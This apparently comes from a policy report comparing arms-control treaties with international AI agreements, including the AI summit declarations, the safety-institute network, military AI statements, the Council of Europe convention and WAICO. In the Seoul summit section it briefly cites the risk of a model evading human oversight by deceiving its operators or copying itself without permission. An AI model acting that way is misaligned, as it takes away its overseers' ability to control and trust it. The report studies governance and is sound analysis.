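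But India kept its military reactors closed to inspectors, and importing uranium for its power stations freed more of its own for bombs. Its arsenal has grown from perhaps 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180. China went on to supply Pakistan with more reactors, and defenders of those sales could cite the waiver given to India. The waiver did not make India a member of the group, which it still wants to join. China objects that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

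The members made an exception to their rule for a democracy that Washington wanted closer ties with, and other governments noticed that this was the reason. An AI agreement that relaxed its conditions for a friendly state would invite the same complaint of favouritism. Conditions that applied to any state in the same position, such as a fixed list of facilities to open to inspectors, would at least give the next applicant requirements it could try to meet.

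### Leaving the room to ban landmines

Humanitarian bans start from the opposite end. Their founders fix the rule first and accept that the most powerful states may stay away.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its members decide by consensus. In 1996, after two years of talks on anti-personnel mines, they agreed on rules for laying and marking them but not on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in little more than a year to sign a complete ban.

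The campaigners and friendly governments who drafted the Mine Ban Treaty changed who took part in the talks as well as where they were held. Full participants at the first conference had to endorse the goal of a ban, and at the final talks in Oslo in 1997 a two-thirds vote could settle disputes. The United States asked there for several changes, including an exception for Korea, and left when the other states refused. Under consensus rules, it could have blocked the treaty. Instead, 122 states signed that December, without the United States, Russia or China.

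The treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, came about in the same way. After Israel used these weapons extensively in Lebanon in 2006, CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted the convention in Dublin in 2008.

In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia and China, proposed a weaker agreement inside the CCW. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones under certain conditions. The states outside the Dublin convention held most of the world's stocks, so the proposal could have brought in the largest owners. About fifty governments, most of them committed to the full ban, blocked it because they thought a new treaty permitting these weapons would undermine the one forbidding them. As a result, the largest owners accepted no new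 limits. That loss may have been small, since the draft would have left newer weapons legal, including types that Russia has since fired into Ukraine.

### What the two bans changed

The members have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. By the end of 2023 they had also destroyed all the cluster munitions they had declared, which contained about 179 million small bombs. These were deep commitments by Downs and colleagues' test, because many members had owned these weapons and planned to use them. Italy had been one of the world's largest exporters of mines.

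Some countries that stayed outside the agreements also changed their behavior. The number of countries producing anti-personnel mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and open trade in them nearly stopped. The United States has not used them since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The ban can't explain all of that, since Congress had already halted American exports in 1992. Cluster munitions are a clearer example. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, said it would stop making them, citing the political climate and falling orders. The United States had not joined the convention, and no law required Textron to stop.

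War undid part of this. Russia has used both weapons on a large scale in Ukraine. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. The Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, fewer than 4,000 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Armed groups that make their own mines cause many of these casualties, and no treaty between governments binds them directly.

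In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster-munitions convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all said they needed mines to deter an invasion. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012. Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension and does not let a state withdraw during a war.

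The states that left the treaty are democracies with strong human rights records, so shared values did not keep them in. They had given up a weapon that a hostile neighbour kept, and once they thought they might need it, the agreement looked one-sided. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, so the threat alone did not decide the matter. About 160 states remain in the treaty, but the departures are concentrated among the members most likely to use mines.

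### A ban without any owners

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons lacks even more of the powers that matter. The UN General Assembly called the negotiations under rules that allowed decisions by vote, and 122 states adopted the text in 2017. The treaty has more than 70 members, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

Nearly all members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build a bomb, so the new ban required little further disarmament from them. It does add duties, such as helping victims of nuclear tests and refusing to host another country's weapons. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. But the nine nuclear-armed states still have around 12,000 warheads and are modernising their arsenals.

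Supporters answer that the treaty is meant to change opinion over decades, and nobody can yet show that it won't. So far, though, its members have kept to strict shared values, but they include almost none of the countries whose behavior the treaty is meant to change. The landmine ban, by contrast, had members from the start that had mines to destroy.

### Autonomous weapons and the 2026 talks

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, now face the choice their predecessors faced in 1996. CCW members have discussed these weapons since 2014. Their expert group's last mandate was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). That mandate ran out in 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by then.

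WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that support for negotiations rose from just over 40 states to more than 70 during one week of talks in 2026. By August, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, the supporters included 66 of the convention's members, slightly more than half. Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the review conference in Geneva that November to open negotiations.

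Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back. He works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so his account is partisan, but it is unusually detailed. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol had alternatives for nearly every important word. The majority then offered a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and an hour and a half later both had been removed.

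The mandate that remained gave states two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will draft the instrument before deciding whether it should be binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement or open to negotiating one.

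The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward", and the new mandate does go a little further than the last one because it calls for an instrument, not just its elements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a legally binding agreement. Two more years under the same consensus rule give Russia and the United States no new reason to concede.

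Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could negotiate by themselves, as in the Ottawa process on landmines, or go through the General Assembly, as the states behind the nuclear ban did. Either route would probably produce a stronger text quite quickly, but it would probably begin without the United States and Russia. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that both countries are among the leading developers of AI weapons and want fewer restrictions on building them.

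### When stigma reaches outsiders

Stigma has influenced states outside an agreement when they could give up a weapon without losing much and people could see the harm it did. Photographs of children who had lost legs showed the harm landmines did, and a rich army had other ways to defend a position. American officials also had allies, investors and voters who cared. Russia's government had much less to fear from any of these groups, and it kept using mines. Even committed members of the agreement changed their minds when a neighbour's security seemed to depend on mines.

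Autonomous weapons fit this pattern badly. The same drone may attack with or without a human decision, depending on its software, and the wreckage may not show which, so a government can deny that it broke the norm. These weapons are also becoming more useful as jamming cuts the radio links between drones and their pilots, so armies would give up more by renouncing them than they did with mines. A ban might still work for autonomous weapons designed to hunt people, which few governments would want to defend in public.

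Limits on training frontier AI would be even harder to spread through stigma. A treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the world's AI compute. Campaigners would have no victims of a training run to show the public until something went wrong, and each of the two governments would see frontier models as a source of power over the other.

Companies may be easier to shame than governments. American AI developers sell to customers in Europe, Japan and Brazil, and compete for researchers who have views on safety. If those countries agreed that releasing an untested model was unacceptable, a developer might test all its models, wherever it released them, to protect its business, much as Textron stopped making a product that was legal. But the pressure would be weaker on a developer whose main customer was its own country's army, and on Chinese companies with few sales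 in the countries that had agreed.

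## What did including China change at Bletchley, Seoul and the later summits?

China signed the main declaration at three of the four AI summits held from 2023 to 2026. The exception was Seoul, where governments described the dangers of AI most precisely. Judging by the documents, the later declarations were less precise more because the hosts wanted to talk about investment and development, and American policy then changed, than because China signed them. China's presence had a clearer effect on how the hosts organised the meetings. From the first summit on, a smaller group without China did the practical work on testing models.

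### One declaration and two guest lists at Bletchley

Britain's decision to invite China to the first summit divided the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

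The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that developers might fail to keep a model's behaviour in line with human intentions.

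The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, twice calls for the protection of human rights but does not mention democracy. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed, so China was not the only government that might have objected to that word.

The declaration committed governments to very little. They agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". The most concrete result that included China was a scientific report. According to a chair's statement on the "State of the Science" report (UK government, 2023), all the countries at Bletchley agreed to support an independent study of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and it became the *International AI Safety Report*.

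A smaller group discussed testing on the second day, when ten countries and the EU met executives from ten American and European organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), they accepted that governments should make sure that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. They planned to share results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely.

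The participants said they would work with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". If they had said "shared values" instead, Singapore would have been an awkward fit because it restricts the press and public protest. The members had more in common as American security partners than as democracies.

Britain played down China's presence on the second day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China was missing from the British list of "like-minded" participants, the official handshakes and the group photograph, and that Britain would not say why. The Chinese science ministry then announced that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day, so Beijing evidently wanted its presence known. By splitting the programme, Britain got China's signature while limiting the status China gained from it, and kept China out of the discussions with companies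 about testing.

The declaration's final text does not show what the drafters gave up to get China to sign. The testing statement offers a rough comparison, since most of the same officials worked on both documents in the same week. It goes further than the declaration on what governments should do about dangerous models, but not on how dangerous the models are.

### Three sets of promises at Seoul

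Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that they used the same invitation list as Bletchley and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The summit produced one document from leaders, one from ministers and one from companies. People often confuse the three documents, so counts of Seoul's signatories vary between 11 and 28.

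The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met online. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), they promised to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". No other main summit declaration commits to democratic values. However, the leaders described the dangers only as a "broad range of risks" and did not mention weapons or loss of control.

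They also attached a plan for their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, to form a network. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) lists ways the institutes might work together, including exchanging information about models' abilities and weaknesses, monitoring accidents and building shared tests. All of this was optional, but it gave officials work they could start on.

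The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) had the support of 27 countries and the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are not on the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The other 25 countries are on both lists. The statement describes two severe risks. A model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state groups in making chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds above which such risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

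The ministers, who were the larger group, said more about safety than the smaller group, which could say more about political values. The ministers mentioned human rights several times but not democracy. Their group included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, but none of these governments prevented it from being specific about weapons or loss of control.

Britain said in its closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, that China had attended in person and joined the safety discussions, but it did not explain why China had not signed. China had already accepted at Bletchley that biotechnology and loss of control were causes for concern, so disagreement about the dangers is an unlikely reason. It may have disliked the thresholds, which could one day limit its companies, or the passage on cooperation between safety institutes,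 since it had no such institute and the leaders had just planned a network without it. It may also have seen little point in signing documents from a summit whose leaders' session had excluded it.

The companies went further than either group of governments. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), they promised "to not develop or deploy" a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. They also agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, safety frameworks explaining how they would measure those risks. More companies had joined by February 2025, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, according to the same page.

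A Chinese developer could therefore accept a stricter promise than its government had signed. But each company set its own thresholds, and no outside body had the power to check them. Many signatories had published frameworks by the Paris summit, though Zhipu had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which soon became China's best-known developers of open-weight models, never joined.

### Paris and New Delhi

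France and India chaired the third summit in Paris in February 2025. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* contrasts it with Bletchley, which Britain had limited to 100 people from about 30 countries. France hosted more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action" and announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and competition. The signatories praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the companies' promises. They wrote nothing about weapons or loss of control, and the only specific risk they promised to address was the one AI poses to "information integrity". The statement omits the thresholds that ministers had wanted to propose before Paris.

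The Paris text does, however, cover rights more fully than the Bletchley one. Its signatories, including China, wanted AI to be "human rights based" and added gender equality and linguistic diversity. The first-day list of signatories has 57 states, including the Vatican, along with international organisations, campaign groups and one AI company, Hugging Face. Six of the Bletchley countries are missing from it: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States.

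The US and British governments had different reasons for refusing to sign the statement. According to CSIS, the Trump administration reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" and didn't deal with "harder questions" about national security, DW reported.

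Vice-President JD Vance also attacked China in his speech, telling delegates that buying cheap technology from authoritarian countries meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". But China's signature probably didn't keep the United States from signing. The United States had signed alongside China at Bletchley, under Joe Biden, and did so again a year after Paris, under Donald Trump.

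That second occasion was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration had 88 endorsements by 21 February and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The 91 endorsers are 89 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

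So many adversaries could endorse the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) because it commits them to so little. It does not contain the words "safety", "frontier" or "human rights". In a short passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", governments recognised the value of industry-led voluntary measures. The word "voluntary" appears ten times and "democratic" once, in the name of a charter for the "Democratic Diffusion of AI", where it means making AI widely available.

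Companies promised less in New Delhi too. Under one of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they would collect evidence on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and productivity. The Indian technology ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, says this would be useful to policymakers. It may well be, but it has little to do with the companies' promise in Seoul to hold back a dangerous model.

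The United States and China, which together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But the declaration has no rules that apply to any chip, so it covers no compute.

### Does breadth explain the softer texts?

| Document | Who agreed | China | United States | Dangers described | Most concrete promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm, cyber and biological risks, loss of control | Joint research on risks |
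| Bletchley testing statement (2023) | 10 countries, EU, 10 companies | No | Yes | Harm to national security and society | Outside tests before and after release |
| Seoul leaders' declaration (2024) | 10 countries, EU | No | Yes | None in particular | Network of safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | 27 countries, EU | No | Yes | Chemical and biological weapons, evading oversight | Work on risk thresholds |
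| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | One company | Several companies | Left to each company | No release if risks stay too high |
| Paris statement (2025) | 57 states on the first day | Yes | No | False or misleading information | Job observatories, a public-interest AI platform |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 89 countries, EU, one UN fund | Yes | Yes | None in particular | Voluntary guides and shared tools |

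The two declarations with the most signatories are among the vaguest on danger, as the theory of large agreements would predict, but the Seoul leaders' declaration is just as vague and had only eleven parties. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, and its signatories were franker about catastrophe than those of any later declaration that China joined. This suggests that political distance between members was not the main problem.

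The best comparison is between the Bletchley declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul, because 25 countries signed both and they were only six months apart. The Seoul statement, which China didn't sign, is more specific. Perhaps the ministers could say more without China, or perhaps China declined to sign because they said more. Either would support the idea of a trade-off between wider membership and a more specific text. But officials had also had more time to study the subject, and Bengio's team had just published an interim version of the scientific report. These two documents aren't enough to tell how much each of these mattered.

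By May 2024, French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the Paris summit. That was six months before Trump won the election and nine months before anyone signed the Paris statement. The French government had already decided to focus less on safety, so neither Chinese pressure at the summit nor the new American policy can be the main cause of that shift. France wanted to attract investors and a large crowd, and a long guest list and a weakly worded statement both helped. CSIS thinks the number of participants made agreement much harder, so wide membership may also have contributed.

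American policy is a more likely explanation than China's inclusion for the changes in the New Delhi declaration. The declaration dropped the Paris statement's references to inclusivity and gender equality, and the United States endorsed it. But Russia and Iran, which had signed neither earlier declaration, also endorsed it, and they had their own reasons to prefer a text that didn't mention human rights. India wanted a summit about development. China had accepted human rights wording at both Bletchley and Paris, so China alone can't explain the change.

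Last-minute bargaining between leaders can't explain it either. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version, except that the list of countries is blank. The draft doesn't record which governments had asked for changes before then.

Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye had endorsed the New Delhi text by late February 2026 rather than hold out for a stronger one. They could also have issued a second, stricter statement among themselves, as some of them did at Bletchley and Seoul. They didn't, which suggests that their own priorities had changed.

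None of these documents is a strong test of the theory, because none required a government to give up anything it valued. The ministers' thresholds would have come closest to doing so, but they made no more progress without China than they might have made with it.

### The safety institutes

The narrower group put most of its practical effort into its institutes. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the plan for a network at the Seoul summit, and the members first met in San Francisco that November. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out to share research, run joint tests, agree on how to interpret the results and help other countries take part.

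The international network of AI safety institutes had ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent in Seoul and were potential members, but that the US government chose Kenya for the last place. Kenya had not signed the statement and has no frontier developer, but it gave the network an African member, which suggests that even a small technical group wanted some breadth.

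The network ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In February the institutes examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In July they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The British institute AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the aim as better test methods. This is a more modest aim than certifying a model as safe, but governments would need such methods before they could trust one another's results.

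The United States, unlike the other nine members, is not among the named participants in either of the 2025 tests, though it remained in the network. This left the country with most of the world's frontier developers out of the network's main joint activity, for reasons unrelated to China.

The word "safety" disappeared from the names in this group as well. The British institute replaced it with "Security" in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which became its coordinator, said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the name reflected the group's "evolving priorities". This suggests that a like-minded group can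 drift from its founding purpose even when no rival is a member.

The members continued their technical work, meeting again in Seoul in July 2026 and completing their first guide to good practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guide is far more detailed than anything in the summit declarations. It covers how to choose what to test, make results comparable and keep proper records. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that testers don't mistake the effect of a badly worded question for a lack of ability.

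The guide is public, so Chinese researchers can use it without belonging to the network. The Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold test questions on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, along with techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Security is a good reason for a group that wants to exchange such questions to stay small, but it would justify excluding any government that might misuse the material, democratic or not.

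Around the time of the Paris summit, China announced the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association links existing universities and research institutes and represents them abroad. CSIS notes that it works somewhat differently from the British and American institutes, which are single government bodies that test models themselves. Foreign institutes therefore have Chinese experts to talk to but no exact equivalent to exchange test results with. China has put more diplomatic effort into its World AI Cooperation Organization, which had 38 members by August 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

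### Military AI

The civilian summits left out military uses of AI, which governments discussed at a separate series of meetings called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States both supported the first REAIM statement, but neither supported the third.

| Statement | Supporters | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action (February 2023) | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
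| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | 58 countries by the end of 2024 | No | Yes |
| Seoul blueprint (September 2024) | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| A Coruña statement (February 2026) | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

The Netherlands hosted the first meeting, in The Hague, and did not invite Russia. The participants issued a general appeal for responsible use and encouraged each country to write its own policy, which required little of them.

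At the same meeting, the US government proposed a more practical text, its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Supporters would review the legality of new systems, test them, train the people who use them and be able to switch off any that did not behave as intended. Much of this was already Pentagon policy, so the United States would have to change less than countries without such rules. The first version also included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed from November 2023 did not. Whatever the reason for dropping that promise, China still never joined.

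The blueprint that governments adopted in Seoul in September 2024 repeated the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that nearly 100 countries attended the summit and that the blueprint was not binding. China did not sign it, but two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could evidently accept the idea, so it more likely objected to the rest of the blueprint or to the forum, which American allies had organised.

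A smaller group tried again at the Paris summit in February 2025 with a statement on human control of AI weapons. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that 26 countries supported it and that Britain and the United States declined.

Spain hosted the third REAIM meeting in A Coruña in February 2026. Its statement set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Thirty-five countries supported it, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States did not, but it had backed similar ideas in its own declaration three years earlier, so the principles were probably not the obstacle. The US government had changed since then, and delegates described strained relations between Washington and its European allies.

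The military series fits the idea of a trade-off better than the civilian one, because support shrank as the statements became more detailed. Even so, China left because of a text that contained at least one promise it soon made elsewhere, and the United States left after a change of president. The 35 countries that remained include several with large armies and one that uses AI-guided drones in combat every day. They can hold one another to the principles, but they have no promise from either of the two countries that spend the most on their armed forces.

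## What is gained and lost by writing political values into an AI agreement?

Governments have negotiated two AI treaties that take opposite approaches to political values. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence commits its parties to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is open to any state, whatever its form of government. Neither treaty limits the training of dangerous models, so they are only indirect evidence about safety agreements. But both, unlike the summit declarations, are meant to be legally binding, and governments usually bargain harder over words that will bind them.

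### What the convention requires

The convention applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its human rights clause requires each party to keep AI consistent with its existing obligations under international and domestic law, and creates no new rights. Each party must also take measures to stop people using AI to undermine democratic institutions, and must protect citizens' ability to join public debate and form their own opinions. The rule-of-law duties cover judicial independence and access to justice.

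If a welfare office used an AI system to help decide who receives disability payments, the government would have to assess the system's risks, document how it works, give rejected applicants enough information to contest the decision, and provide an authority to hear their complaints. Governments must also consider whether to ban uses of AI that they find incompatible with the agreement's political values.

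Much of what worries people about frontier AI falls outside the treaty. It does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights. A developer could therefore train an extremely dangerous model without being subject to the treaty.

### Making room for the United States

The Council's 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Russia was absent because the Council had expelled it in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

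The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. An early draft covered AI whether a public body or a company was responsible for it. American negotiators, with support from Britain, Canada and others, wanted the treaty to bind governments and let each country decide whether to include companies. The EU, which was finishing its own AI Act, wanted companies covered.

Under the compromise, every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from all other companies, either by applying the convention's principles and duties to them in full or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party announces its choice in a declaration, which it may change later.

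The Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in its treaty register, records three such declarations as of October 2026. Norway chose to apply the duties to companies in full, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine, which hopes to join the EU, chose other measures and so became the first government to take the option Washington had wanted. The United States has not announced its choice.

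The convention also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. This suited the United States, but European governments wanted similar freedom and had secured a national security exclusion in the AI Act. Defence was never part of the negotiations, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes military matters.

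Another clause lets federal states limit their obligations where their constitutions leave a matter to states or provinces, which helps the United States and Canada. Because the human rights clause refers to each party's existing obligations, the United States doesn't have to accept the European Convention on Human Rights.

The United States also influenced how the agreement was drafted. In early 2023 negotiators moved the drafting into a group limited to governments that might join, which shut out the campaign groups that had been following the talks as observers. The United States had reportedly asked for this because it did not want its negotiating positions made public.

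### Whether the concessions were worth it

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned in March 2024 that the draft was so general and declaratory that countries would apply it differently. When the treaty opened for signature that September, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told Reuters that its duties were too broad and too full of caveats to enforce reliably. She also objected to its double standard for companies and public bodies.

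Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's secretary general, called the treaty a "strong and balanced text" and credited an "open and inclusive approach" to drafting, as quoted in Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*. Campaigners excluded from the drafting group would dispute that the approach was open and inclusive. A better argument for the compromise is that a treaty without the United States would have left out most of the world's frontier developers and largely repeated rules the EU was already adopting.

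The concession on companies also resembles Gilligan's solution to the trade-off, in which members of one agreement accept different limits. The EU did not have to loosen the AI Act to bring in the United States. People in countries that choose the weaker option get less protection, but a stricter text would have protected them better only if their governments had still joined, and some might not have.

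Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, joining the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay, the EU and others (Council of Europe, 2026). But only five of the eleven countries outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate the convention have signed it. Australia and Mexico are among the six that have not.

Only the EU had ratified the convention by late October 2026, so it was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 members outside the EU that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. The convention will enter into force at least three months after it has the ratifications it needs.

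The convention's duties do not bind a country until it ratifies, although international law expects a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose in the meantime. The negotiators weakened the text to gain the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. The United States signed under Joe Biden but has not ratified, and may never do so. The EU has very little of the world's AI compute, and its own law already required most of what it promised. By the test that Downs and colleagues use, the convention so far has very little depth.

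The governments that disagreed about companies in this bargaining were nearly all democracies, and no authoritarian rival took part. They disagreed because they regulate business differently and have different industries to protect. Founders who limit an AI agreement to democracies should expect the same arguments.

### An organisation without a values test

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). It is outside the United Nations system, as Caixin Global (2026) reports, but its founding agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter. The ministry counted 38 founding members in November 2026, four months after WAICO's launch.

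China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first member to ratify it, 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. A foreign ministry spokesman said at a briefing that China would now work to get the organisation running. WAICO has grown faster than the European convention, but in late 2026 it was at a similar legal stage.

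| | Council of Europe convention | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Council members and the states that helped negotiate it; others by invitation | Any state |
| Values in the text | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | National sovereignty, diversity of civilisations, fair access to AI |
| Signatories | 20 states and the EU | 38 states |
| First ratification | EU, May 2026 | China, November 2026 |
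| Main purpose | To protect people from harmful uses of AI | To spread AI skills, technology and common standards |

In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, gives a fuller account of how WAICO should work. A Council will make the decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The organisation will train people, arrange joint research, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. RCC, a telecommunications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards as another function in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

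China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports a specific offer from China, Xi's pledge of 5,000 AI training places over five years. The organisation's aims also include reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but the published accounts describe no limits on dangerous models and no inspections. The organisation can easily keep its membership open because members have so little to comply with.

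SESEC lists 37 of the members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It quotes a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half the world's population, though two-fifths is closer. They include democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, along with Myanmar's military government and Iran. None of the 37 belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies.

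### A map of fifteen bodies

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how unusual this combination is. They coded fifteen AI agreements and institutions by who could join, how complete their machinery was and which principles they emphasised. For the principles, they used this index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

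Each principle scores 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative total means a body leans towards rights and safety, and a positive total means it leans towards sovereignty and development. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the European convention −1.5 and WAICO +2.

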